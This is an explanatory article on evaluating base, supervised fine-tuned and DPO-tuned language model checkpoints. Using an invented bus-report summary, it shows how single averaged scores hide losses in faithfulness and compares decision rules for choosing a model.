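# Comparing base, supervised fine-tuned and preference-tuned language models: why one metric misleads

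## The three kinds of model and the qualities being compared

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models in stages and can save a version, called a checkpoint, at any point. The base model is the checkpoint from the end of the first stage, in which the model only learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers to prompts. Preference tuning, which usually follows, trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make it more likely to produce answers like the better one. A developer or outside reviewer who has all three checkpoints often wants to know which one to use, or whether a stage of training was worth its cost.

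The usual way to compare the three kinds of model is to give them the same prompts and score their answers. But an answer has several qualities, and training can improve one while another stays the same or gets worse.

### One request, three answers

Take an invented case. A user pastes in this short report and asks for a summary in three bullet points:

The town's buses carried 412 passengers a day in March, against 350 in March last year. In January the council cut the single fare from £2.00 to £1.50 and added a Sunday service on Route 3. In a survey of 120 passengers, 54 said they used to make the trip by car. The council will review the fare in September.

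The base model produces this:

> Buses carried 412 passengers a day in March and 350 the March before. The fare is £1.50 since January, it was £2.00, and Route 3 runs on Sundays now. Of 120 passengers in the survey 54 used to make the trip by car. The fare review is in September. Summarise the report in five bullet points. Summarise the report in one sentence. Summarise the

The SFT model is much tidier:

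Daily bus passengers rose from 350 to 412 in a year. The council cut the single fare to £1.20 and added a Sunday service on Route 3. It will review the fare in September.

The preference-tuned model has more polish still:

Buses carried 412 passengers a day in March, up 18% from 350 a year earlier. Travel is cheaper and easier, as a single fare now costs £1.50 and Route 3 runs on Sundays. Some 45% of surveyed passengers used to make the trip by car, and the switch to buses has eased congestion in the town centre.

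The fare in the second answer is wrong. Nothing in the report supports the congestion claim in the third (the 18% and the 45% are fine, since they follow from the report's figures by arithmetic). Scores by eye might look like this:

| Answer | Three bullets? | Style, 1 to 5 | Claims the report supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT | yes | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Preference-tuned | yes | 5 | 4 of 5 |

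If the reviewer wants one number, they could count format as 0 or 1, divide style by five and average the three columns. This gives 0.40 for the base model, 0.78 for the SFT model and 0.93 for the preference-tuned model. Under a stricter rule that gives credit for faithfulness only when every claim has support, the averages become 0.40, 0.53 and 0.67, and the order stays the same. The base model ranks last both times, even though its answer is the only one that a reader could safely repeat to the council.

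### How developers make the three models

A base model is trained only to predict the next token from the preceding ones, using a very large body of text, much of it from the web. It therefore continues a prompt as a document might. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Even without tuning, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, correctly completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, but it then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI tuned from the same base, also named Bush, added the dates of two terms in office and stopped.

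Researchers disagree about how much tuning adds beyond form. The LIMA paper, on fine-tuning with a small set of examples, proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert thinks this is wrong, and points out that reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a suite of reasoning tests. If the LIMA view were exactly right, the three checkpoints would differ in style but hardly at all in substance. A comparison therefore has to measure differences in substance without assuming the answer.

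For SFT, developers collect prompts with good answers and put both into a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. Training then lowers the average, over all these pairs, of the negative log-likelihood of the example answer, which is the standard loss according to *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026). For one pair it is

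$$\text{loss}_{\text{SFT}}(x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt is $x$, and $y$ is its example answer, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. The term $p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gives $y_t$, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so the model learns to write answers and not user queries.

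A token the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is therefore lower the more closely the model imitates the example answer, token by token. Probability given to any other token raises the loss by the same amount whether that token is a synonym or a mistake. If the example has "fell", probability on "rose" raises the loss as much as probability on "dropped". The formula also has no term for agreement with a source. If the person who wrote an example answer added a fact from memory, the model lowers its loss by learning to add facts that aren't in the source.

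The form of a model's answers changes quickly under this loss. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a base model of about one billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the template markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and ends its output after the answer.

Preference tuning needs a different kind of data: a prompt, two answers, and a mark on the better one. The older method fits a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to these choices, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without the reward model. They start from the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on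 the difference between the two answers' rewards. They then show that a model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone and so cancels in the difference. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO). For one pair of answers it takes two steps to write down:

$$s(y)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

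Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one, and training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole answer, and $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. The shift $s(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer. Larger values of the positive number $\beta$ keep the model closer to the reference. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

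At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the gap is 5, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss also falls to 0.47 if the preferred answer drops by 1 and the rejected one by 6. It depends only on the gap between the two shifts, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Lambert describes this second pattern, in which both answers lose probability but the rejected one loses more, as a known weakness of DPO. It is less clear where the lost probability goes, though one suggestion is that it goes to answers outside the training data.

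The formula doesn't include the reason for a preference either. If a labeller picked the third bus summary over the second for its bold headings, DPO would favour the whole answer, including the congestion claim. What the model learns depends on how the pairs are built, which varies a good deal. For the reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, a fully open family of models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) paired preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. In *FinRegQA-EU*, a study of questions about EU financial regulation, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) targeted faithfulness directly by making the rejected answers worse, either swapping in the wrong law or article or inserting invented citations and claims.

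The Olmo 3 work also shows that a model learns different things from the same text under the two losses. Further SFT on the preferred answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on those answers, each paired with a weaker one, raised it to 72.9. The benchmarks cover mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following, so the result settles nothing about faithfulness.

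### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Many current models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one against a known solution or a set of tests, and training shifts the model towards the answers that passed. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and this method as teaching judgment against a program. Part of the evidence about training and faithfulness comes from models trained this way.

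Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no fixed place in the training order. In Olmo 3 it comes last, after SFT and DPO. DeepSeek R1, the open model that made the method popular, had a large round of it before the main SFT stage and another round at the end. Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent projects on reasoning models leave out preference tuning. By 2026 some developers train ten or so specialist models and distil them into one. A model card that uses the labels "base" and "instruct" may therefore leave out several stages between the two.

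The published scores for Olmo 3 Think 7B show why it is useful to have every checkpoint. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the SFT checkpoint scored 77.9, the DPO checkpoint 75.9 and the final model 88.2. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model chooses between answers to open-ended requests, the three scored 43.9, 50.6 and 52.1. Preference tuning accounts for most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and a small loss on IFEval. The final jump on IFEval is less surprising given that the reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model for satisfying the same kind of constraints.

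### Five qualities of an answer

Format conformance is whether an answer has the required form, such as three bullets, valid JSON, at most a hundred words, or a final answer in a marked place. Three bullets about another town's buses would conform but be useless as a summary of the report.

Researchers disagree about how to classify format failures. *HalluScan* (2026) puts broken constraints in a separate category, "instruction hallucination". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, counts conflict with the user's instructions as one form of unfaithfulness. Under the survey's definition, the base model's summary would be unfaithful because it lacks bullets, even though all five of its claims are correct. *HalluScan*'s classification works better for comparing training stages. SFT changes format more readily than other qualities, so a faithfulness score that includes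 format will rise after SFT for that reason alone.

Style is how an answer reads, apart from its content. It covers length, tone, headings, lists and confidence. A list counts as format if the user asked for one and as style if the model chose to add it. The bold phrases in the third bus summary are style, because removing them would still leave three bullets and an unsupported claim about congestion. Confidence is hard to separate from content. "The survey suggests" and "the survey proves" differ in tone, but they also make different claims, and so do "45% of surveyed passengers" and "45% of passengers".

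Faithfulness is whether an answer asserts only what the supplied source supports and does not distort it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) turns this into a yes-or-no test. Let $R$ be the source and $a$ the answer, and write $R\models c$ when the source gives sufficient evidence for a claim $c$. Then

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c\in\text{claims}(a): R\not\models c\right]$$

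equals 1, marking a failure, when at least one claim in the answer lacks support. The second and third bus summaries both fail, in different ways. The £1.20 fare contradicts the report, which makes it an intrinsic error. The report neither supports nor contradicts the congestion claim, and the name for such an addition is an extrinsic error. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates the same split with a news article on vaccines. The article records that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary in which the regulator rejected it is an intrinsic error, and a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, is an extrinsic one.

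Factuality is whether an answer is true of the world, whatever the supplied source contains. Suppose the bus report's figure of 412 passengers for March is a misprint and the true figure was 214. A summary that repeats 412 is then faithful but false. If traffic counts from elsewhere show that congestion did ease, the third summary's claim is true but still unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage in which water has a smell. A summary that describes water as odorless is correct but unfaithful to that passage.

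Published scores sometimes combine truth and agreement with a reference. An answer fails the factual test in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* if a checkable claim is untrue or if any claim contradicts the reference. The claim that water is odorless, though true, would therefore fail if the reference said otherwise.

How often additions are true seems to depend on the model. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined one-sentence news summaries from the models of its day. More than 70% contained intrinsic or extrinsic errors. Most of the errors were extrinsic, and over 90% of those additions were also false, so a reviewer could treat "not in the source" as a fair sign of "wrong". *FaithBench* had people annotate summaries from ten 2024 models, using examples on which automatic detectors disagreed, and labelled harmless additions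 "benign". In 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. That model ranked fourth of the ten when only clear, unwelcome errors counted, and seventh when doubtful and benign ones counted too. Its rank therefore depends on which of the two qualities a team cares about.

In research on reasoning models, "faithfulness" often refers instead to whether a model's written reasoning reflects the process that led to its answer.

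Overall preference is which answer a person or a judge model would choose. The choice combines the other qualities, with unstated weights that depend on what the chooser can see. Someone who sees only the three bus summaries will probably choose the third. The council officer who wrote the report might well choose the first, regardless of format, because it is the only one without a mistake.

### Heuristic scores and judge scores

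A heuristic score comes from a fixed rule, so the same answer always gets the same score. The simplest are format checks, which count bullets or words or try to parse the output as JSON. Exact match compares the final answer with a key, and needs an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the model's text. For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues normalise the answer, then use algebra software to compare it with the key so that equivalent expressions match.

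Overlap measures compare an answer with a reference text that someone has already accepted as good. The best known is ROUGE, which in its basic form is the share of the reference's words that reappear in the answer. If the reference is the nine-word sentence "The council cut the fare to £1.50 in January", an answer that is identical except for a fare of £1.20 shares eight words and scores 0.89. "Since January a single ticket costs £1.50" is correct but shares only two words and scores 0.22. The example is extreme, but *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* found the same tendency in real summaries. ROUGE tracked human judgments of faithfulness less well than entailment measures, which assess whether the source implies the summary.

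Entailment measures come from trained classifiers, so they fall between rule-based scoring and scoring by a judge. *HalluScan* calls such classifiers particularly effective at detecting unfaithfulness. But on the hard cases in *FaithBench*, the True-NLI classifier reached a balanced accuracy of only 50.6%, about the same as random guessing.

Citation match treats an answer as a set of references. Rakhmasari and colleagues extract the set $C(a)$ of legal provisions that an answer cites and compare it with the set $C(a^*)$ in the regulator's official answer:

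$$P=\frac{|C(a)\cap C(a^*)|}{|C(a)|},\qquad R=\frac{|C(a)\cap C(a^*)|}{|C(a^*)|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's citations that are right, recall $R$ is the share of the official citations that the answer found, and $F_1$ combines them. Suppose the official answer cites two articles. An answer with five citations, one of them right, has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.5 and an $F_1$ of 0.29. An answer with only that correct citation has an $F_1$ of 0.67. The rule is useful because it penalizes invented citations, but it doesn't measure whether the sentence beside a correct citation describes the article accurately.

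A judge score comes from a language model asked to assess answers. In single-answer grading, the judge marks one answer at a time. Rakhmasari and colleagues had three judge models mark each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and citation quality, and averaged the marks. In pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its answer.

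A model's win rate depends on how ties are counted. A model that wins 60 prompts out of 100, loses 30 and ties 10 has a win rate of 60%, or 65% if each tie counts as half a win. Some win rates also come from marking each answer separately instead of asking a judge to choose between two. Rakhmasari and colleagues compare such marks question by question, partly because judge models asked to choose between two answers tend to favour the one they see first. Their DPO model gained 0.11 points in average mark over the untuned model and had a win rate of 49%. Whether 49% is a lead depends on how many questions were tied.

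The qualities a judge can grade also depend on what its prompt contains. During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 used judges both with a reference answer and, for open-ended chat, without one. A judge without the source can assess format and style and check some facts from memory, but it cannot check faithfulness to that source. Given only the second and third bus summaries, it could see that the fares differ but not which one was in the report.

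## Deciding what to measure and how the scores will settle the choice

Before running the three models, a reviewer has to choose what to measure and how to combine the scores. Either choice can change which model ranks first.

### Different tests, different winners

The table shows five of the twenty results that Ettinger and colleagues published for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a model that answers without writing out its reasoning first. "Final" is the checkpoint after reinforcement learning.

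| Test | What it scores | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | how often a judge model prefers the answer to a reference model's, adjusted for length | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval | instructions that a program can check, such as word limits | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MATH | final answers to competition mathematics problems | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| PopQA | short factual questions, answered from memory | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
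| Safety | average of six tests of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The final checkpoint leads on fifteen of the twenty rows, DPO on four, and SFT on one, safety. The final checkpoint is a reasonable default, but a team building a chat assistant and a team worried about misuse could each point to a row where another checkpoint does better.

The 0.4-point drop on IFEval from SFT to DPO could easily be noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran their tests three times on each of 14 models, and the average standard deviation was 0.88 points for IFEval, 1.24 for AlpacaEval, 0.25 for MATH and 0.16 for PopQA. The gaps on AlpacaEval, MATH and PopQA are many times larger than these standard deviations. The standard deviations only cover variation between runs on the same prompts, and a different set of prompts would add more.

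The safety row averages six tests. It fell by just three points from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, but results on one of the tests, WildJailbreak, changed far more. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. The SFT checkpoint refused 83.5% of the harmful requests, and the DPO checkpoint refused only 51.5%. The share of harmless requests answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%, so the DPO checkpoint answered more requests of both kinds.

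None of the twenty rows tests faithfulness to a supplied source. SimpleQA and LitQA2 come closest, since the model can search the web or a collection of scientific papers before it answers. But the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, even if the retrieved text doesn't support it. The 7B Instruct model scored 38.2 on LitQA2 with search and 24.4 even without it. A team that wants a model to summarise documents can't tell from this table which checkpoint will be faithful to them.

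The base model is also missing. The Olmo team tests its tuned models only on text the models generate, but uses multiple-choice tests during pretraining, so the scores aren't comparable. To learn what SFT added, a reviewer has to run all three models on the same prompts.

Training towards a single metric makes that metric a worse guide to a model's quality. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the SFT checkpoint of the 7B reasoning model, using only instruction-following prompts. As IFEval scores rose, AlpacaEval scores fell. The reward depended only on whether an answer met every constraint in the prompt, so an unhelpful reply with the right number of words earned the full reward. When the team added mathematics, code and general chat, with a judge model grading the chat answers, IFEval reached a similar level and AlpacaEval stayed high.

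Mixing the data doesn't always prevent the trade-off. The 32B Instruct model also had mixed training, and its AlpacaEval score dropped by ten points between DPO and the final checkpoint. When the team extended the 32B reasoning model's reinforcement learning run from 750 to 2,300 steps, its IFEval score rose from 89.0 to 93.8 and its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

A metric that a training stage targeted shouldn't be the main evidence that the stage was worthwhile. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) finds that the risk from benchmark-specific training is concentrated among models that are already competitive, where gains on a few tasks can change the ranking. Successive checkpoints of one model often score close enough for this to happen.

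### How an average can hide a loss

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) made an early and influential case for measuring several qualities at once. Most benchmarks at the time reported accuracy and left qualities such as toxicity to separate tests. HELM scored 30 models on 16 core tasks, applying seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, robustness and efficiency, to each task wherever possible (98 of the 112 combinations of task and measure). This can show a model's strengths and weaknesses on the same task. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best accuracy at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the questions contained small changes such as typos.

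People choosing between models usually average each model's scores into one. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, report a case in which the average is close to useless. They applied DPO to an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of answers to coding problems. The average over 14 tests barely changed, from 50.09 to 50.16, even though HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose from 57.9 to 70.7 and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1. Eight of the 14 scores fell.

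An average can also rise a long way while one quality gets worse. Suppose a reviewer has each of the three models summarise 100 documents and gets these invented scores:

| | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: % of answers in the required form | 40 | 95 | 96 |
| Style: average mark out of 100 | 30 | 60 | 85 |
| Faithfulness: % of answers with no unsupported claim | 82 | 80 | 72 |
| Average | 50.7 | 78.3 | 84.3 |

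DPO wins by six points even though it is the least faithful of the three. An unsupported claim appears in 28% of its summaries, compared with 20% of SFT's, but its 25-point gain in style outweighs the difference.

The reviewer might respond by giving faithfulness more weight. Let $w$ be its weight, with the rest split equally between format and style. The scores for the two tuned models are then

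$$\text{SFT}=77.5\,(1-w)+80\,w,\qquad \text{DPO}=90.5\,(1-w)+72\,w$$

where 77.5 and 90.5 are each model's average for format and style. The two scores are equal when $13(1-w)=8w$, which gives $w=13/21$, or about 0.62. DPO therefore leads until faithfulness carries about 62% of the weight. SFT leads from there to about 96%, and only beyond that does the base model win. A reviewer who thought faithfulness mattered most and gave it half the weight would still end up with the least faithful model.

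The effect of the weights also depends on how the scores are scaled. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for choosing models in high-stakes fields, rescales each quality so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1 before applying the weights. With equal weights, the invented scores become 0.33 for the base model, 0.78 for SFT and 0.67 for DPO, so SFT wins. If the reviewer drops the last-place base model and rescales, the order of the other two reverses, and DPO wins by 0.67 to 0.33. SFT had earned credit for format and style because it scored well above the base model's 40 and 30. Once the base model is gone, SFT has the lowest score on both qualities and gets 0 for each.

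Averaging ranks instead of scores has the same weakness. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models by their average position on accuracy, speed and answer length, using HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

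When scores are weighted equally, the shortest test also contributes most of the noise in the average, because sampling noise shrinks as a test gets longer. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes this effect for a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. Suppose a program checks format on 1,000 answers, but people have time to check faithfulness on only 50. The standard error is about 0.6 points for a format rate of 96% and 6.3 points for a faithfulness rate of 72%, so almost all the noise in the average comes from faithfulness.

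The choice of weights doesn't always matter. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how models use tools on financial tasks, averages nine metrics, six from judge models and three from fixed rules. Giving the two groups equal weight raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.79 to 0.83 but hardly affected the ranking. If one model is better than another at nearly everything, any sensible weights will rank it higher. Relying on this is risky with checkpoints from successive training stages, because each stage aims at some qualities more than others.

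### Other ways to turn scores into a choice

Averaging is only one possible rule. On the invented scores, the rules lead to these choices:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest equal-weight average | DPO |
| Highest minimum score | DPO |
| Majority of the three measures | DPO |
| Faithfulness of at least 75%, then highest average | SFT |
| At least as good on every measure | none |
| Largest share of answers passing both format and faithfulness | SFT |

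A minimum threshold for faithfulness stops a model from making up for poor faithfulness with good style. The threshold has to depend on how much harm an unsupported claim would do and whether anyone will check the summary before it goes out. With a threshold of 70% instead of 75%, DPO qualifies again and wins. At 95%, all three models fail, a useful result that an average can't give because some model always has the highest average. *MERCI Cards* allows hard limits on cost and response time for the same reason, and has the team record them.

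A large enough penalty can have the same effect as a threshold. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a system that picks the best of several machine translations using automatic quality scores. The system subtracts a penalty if a translation seems to be in the wrong language, which kept such translations out of the final selection. Without the penalty, the system returned 162 documents in the wrong language, and the main quality score rose by 0.05. A small penalty for unfaithful answers could likewise fail to exclude them if the gain in style were larger than the penalty.

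Picking the model with the highest minimum score favours DPO here, so it does not provide a similar safeguard. The minimums are 30 for the base model, 60 for SFT (its style mark) and 72% for DPO (its faithfulness rate). The rule compares a style mark with a faithfulness rate as if they were on the same scale.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, also puts DPO first, with 84 against 77 for SFT and 46 for the base model. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a geometric mean, but only for cases where a necessary quality fails completely. If three signals are at 0.9 and a fourth is at zero, the ordinary average is still 0.68, while the geometric mean falls almost to zero. A faithfulness rate of 72% is too far from zero for the geometric mean to help.

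Scoring rules that heavily penalize low scores can also make the result depend mostly on a few cases. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up code, uses a harmonic mean over 498 tasks. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that one task with a near-zero score accounted for 33.6% of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's result.

Dominance needs no weights. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Few people would dispute a choice made this way, but the rule often leaves several candidates. In the example it eliminates none, and the base model remains only because it leads SFT by two points in faithfulness, which is two summaries out of 100. If the team had agreed beforehand to ignore gaps of less than three points, SFT would dominate the base model. The team would then have to decide whether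 25 points of style are worth eight points of faithfulness.

If each measure counts as one vote, DPO beats SFT two to one. One of DPO's votes comes from a one-point lead on format. If two more of its 100 answers had been in the wrong format, SFT would have won instead.

Votes can also form a cycle. On MMLU's formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues compared three models on accuracy, speed and answer length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. When they searched sets of three metrics, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles depend heavily on the choice of metrics. The votes always gave a consistent order with three measures of accuracy, but did so in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Format, style and faithfulness differ from one another at least as much as accuracy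 and speed do, so a reviewer who uses votes should check for cycles.

When the models have no consistent order, Gordienko and colleagues suggest choosing the one that beats each of the others, if it exists. Otherwise, they suggest taking the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choosing within that group by what matters most for the application. If three checkpoints form a cycle, the group contains all three, so the reviewer still has to decide how much faithfulness matters.

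Developers often mix several rules. For the Olmo 3 Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues ranked the reinforcement learning checkpoints by average score and broke ties using tests on which longer answers don't help. They then tried the models by hand, in a "vibe test", to catch faults the test suite didn't cover. At the DPO stage they accepted lower benchmark scores to get shorter answers, because testers almost always preferred them. A vibe test can quickly reveal rambling or odd formatting, but it won't reveal an invented detail unless the tester checks the source.

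### The share of answers that pass every check

A person who asks for a summary needs that one summary to be both in the right form and faithful. The most direct measure is therefore the share of answers that pass both checks, and separate averages don't determine it. If a share $p$ of answers passes one check and a share $q$ passes the other, then

$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\;\text{share passing both}\;\le\;\min(p,q)$$

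For DPO, 96% of answers are valid and 72% are faithful, so the share that passes both checks could be anywhere from 68% to 72%. In 100 answers, four have the wrong form and 28 contain an unsupported claim. If all four are among the 28, 72 answers pass both checks. If none are, 68 do.

The same calculation gives 75% to 80% for SFT. Its worst case is better than DPO's best case, so SFT wins on this measure no matter how the failures overlap. The base model can't do better than 40%, because only 40% of its answers have the right form.

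A third check makes the averages much less informative. Suppose the style figures were also pass rates, with 60% of SFT's answers and 85% of DPO's good enough to send out. The share passing all three checks would then be between 35% and 60% for SFT and between 53% and 72% for DPO. DPO is probably ahead, but the ranges overlap, so the only way to be sure is to count the individual answers that pass all three. A reviewer should therefore keep every check's result for every answer, not just the averages.

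*Beyond Compilation* (2026) applies a joint rule to models that translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation is accepted only if it compiles and two judge models each give it at least 9 out of 10 for keeping the original meaning. The compile rate minus the acceptance rate is the share of translations that compile but are rejected by the judges. Some of these are mistranslations, but others are rejected because the judges made errors or the original statement was ambiguous, so the reliability of a joint pass rate depends on the checks used.

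A joint rate also treats all failures alike, so a summary with four bullets instead of three fails just like one with an invented fare. If simple code could fix the bullets, the format check may not belong in the joint rate. The checks also need to cover completeness, or a model could pass by writing three accurate bullets that leave out most of the document.

### The case against many metrics

Measuring more things takes more money and computing time. HELM took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. Ettinger and colleagues used 10% to 20% of their computing budget on evaluation while developing the training recipe on their 7B model.

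Comparing three checkpoints on one task is a much smaller job. The reviewer generates each answer once and can then apply several checks to it. Format checks cost almost nothing, but faithfulness is expensive to check if people have to read the sources. *Metritocracy* (2025) proposes saving money by selecting a small set of metrics that represents the full set. This makes sense when many metrics overlap, but a selection that represents the majority could leave out faithfulness, the only measure in the invented scores on which DPO does worse than SFT.

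Cherry-picking is a more serious objection. The Olmo table has twenty rows, and someone could select rows that favor any of its three checkpoints. A favorable row can also arise by chance. If a reviewer compared two equally good models on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there would be a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference.

Picking the best of many candidates has a similar effect, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that top leaderboard scores are overstated for this reason. In its analysis of February 2026 data from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, the top 13 models were too close to separate. Developers face the same problem when they train many versions of a DPO model and keep the one with the highest score. Testing that version on a fresh set of prompts gives a fairer estimate of how good it is.

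Before scores can be averaged, someone has to decide how many points of style make up for an unsupported claim, and they may do so without thinking by leaving the weights equal. A single average therefore only looks more decisive than a page of separate scores, which some people object to because it gives a manager no clear winner.

The best reply to both objections is to write down the primary measure, the thresholds and the rule before anyone sees the results. For the bus summaries, a plan could be this short:

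- Primary measure: the share of 400 summaries that have three bullets and no unsupported claim.
- Threshold: at least 75% of a model's summaries must be faithful.
- Rule: among the models that meet the threshold, choose the one with the highest primary score. If the top two are within three points, choose the one with the better style mark.
- If no model meets the threshold, use none of them.

The team can still report twenty other scores, but those scores no longer determine the choice. Under this plan, the team would choose SFT based on the invented results. Lowering the threshold to 70% would let DPO qualify, but SFT would still have the higher primary score. A colleague who cares more about style can argue for a lower threshold and for style as the primary measure, but has to do so before anyone knows that the two changes together would make DPO the winner.

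The plan may turn out to be wrong, for example because the faithfulness check has a bug or the prompts are nothing like what users send. The team should then change the plan, record what it changed and why, and run the comparison again on new prompts.

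## Prompting the models fairly and separating format from content

The plan for the bus summaries settles how to choose a model from the scores. The scores still depend on the text each model receives and on how a program parses the answers. Either can shift a comparison by tens of points even when the answers are equally good.

### Why the same prompt can be unfair

Giving all three models the same prompt can be unfair to some of them. SFT and preference tuning use prompts laid out in a chat template, but a base model's training data may contain few texts that look like that. To a base model, the template's markers are just unusual text that could continue in many ways. Removing the template puts the tuned models at a disadvantage instead, because they then get a layout they weren't trained on.

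A template can also contain instructions that the reviewer never chose. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared base models with models that developers had trained from them by reinforcement learning. One of Lyu's two prompts did not ask for any format, but the template for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, adds a default message asking for the final answer in a box. Lyu also had to exclude one pair of models from the pooled results because their templates differed. It's worth saving the exact text that each model receives, with the template applied.

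Base models often keep writing after they have answered the question. Documents that contain one question often contain several, so a base model may answer correctly and then write and answer another question. Suppose a reviewer asks for the new single fare in the bus report. The base model writes "The answer is £1.50" and continues with "Which route runs on Sundays? The answer is Route 3." A program that takes the last phrase after "the answer is" will record "Route 3" and mark the model wrong.

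In Lyu's tests, almost all outputs from the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the 2,048-token limit. On some benchmarks, an extractor could find an answer in fewer than 10% of the base model's outputs, compared with more than 80% for a model trained from it. The usual remedy is a stop rule, which cuts off the output when the model begins a new question. The rule needs testing, since one that stops at the first blank line would cut some summaries to a single bullet. The reviewer should also report how many of each model's outputs reach the length limit.

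Base models often need worked examples too. For the bus report, the prompt could start with two other short reports, each followed by a three-bullet summary and a line of dashes. This gives the base model a pattern to continue, including where to stop. The example summaries have to be faithful, because one with an added fact would give the model a pattern for adding facts. Someone should also check that names and figures from the examples don't turn up in the answers.

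### What each way of prompting measures

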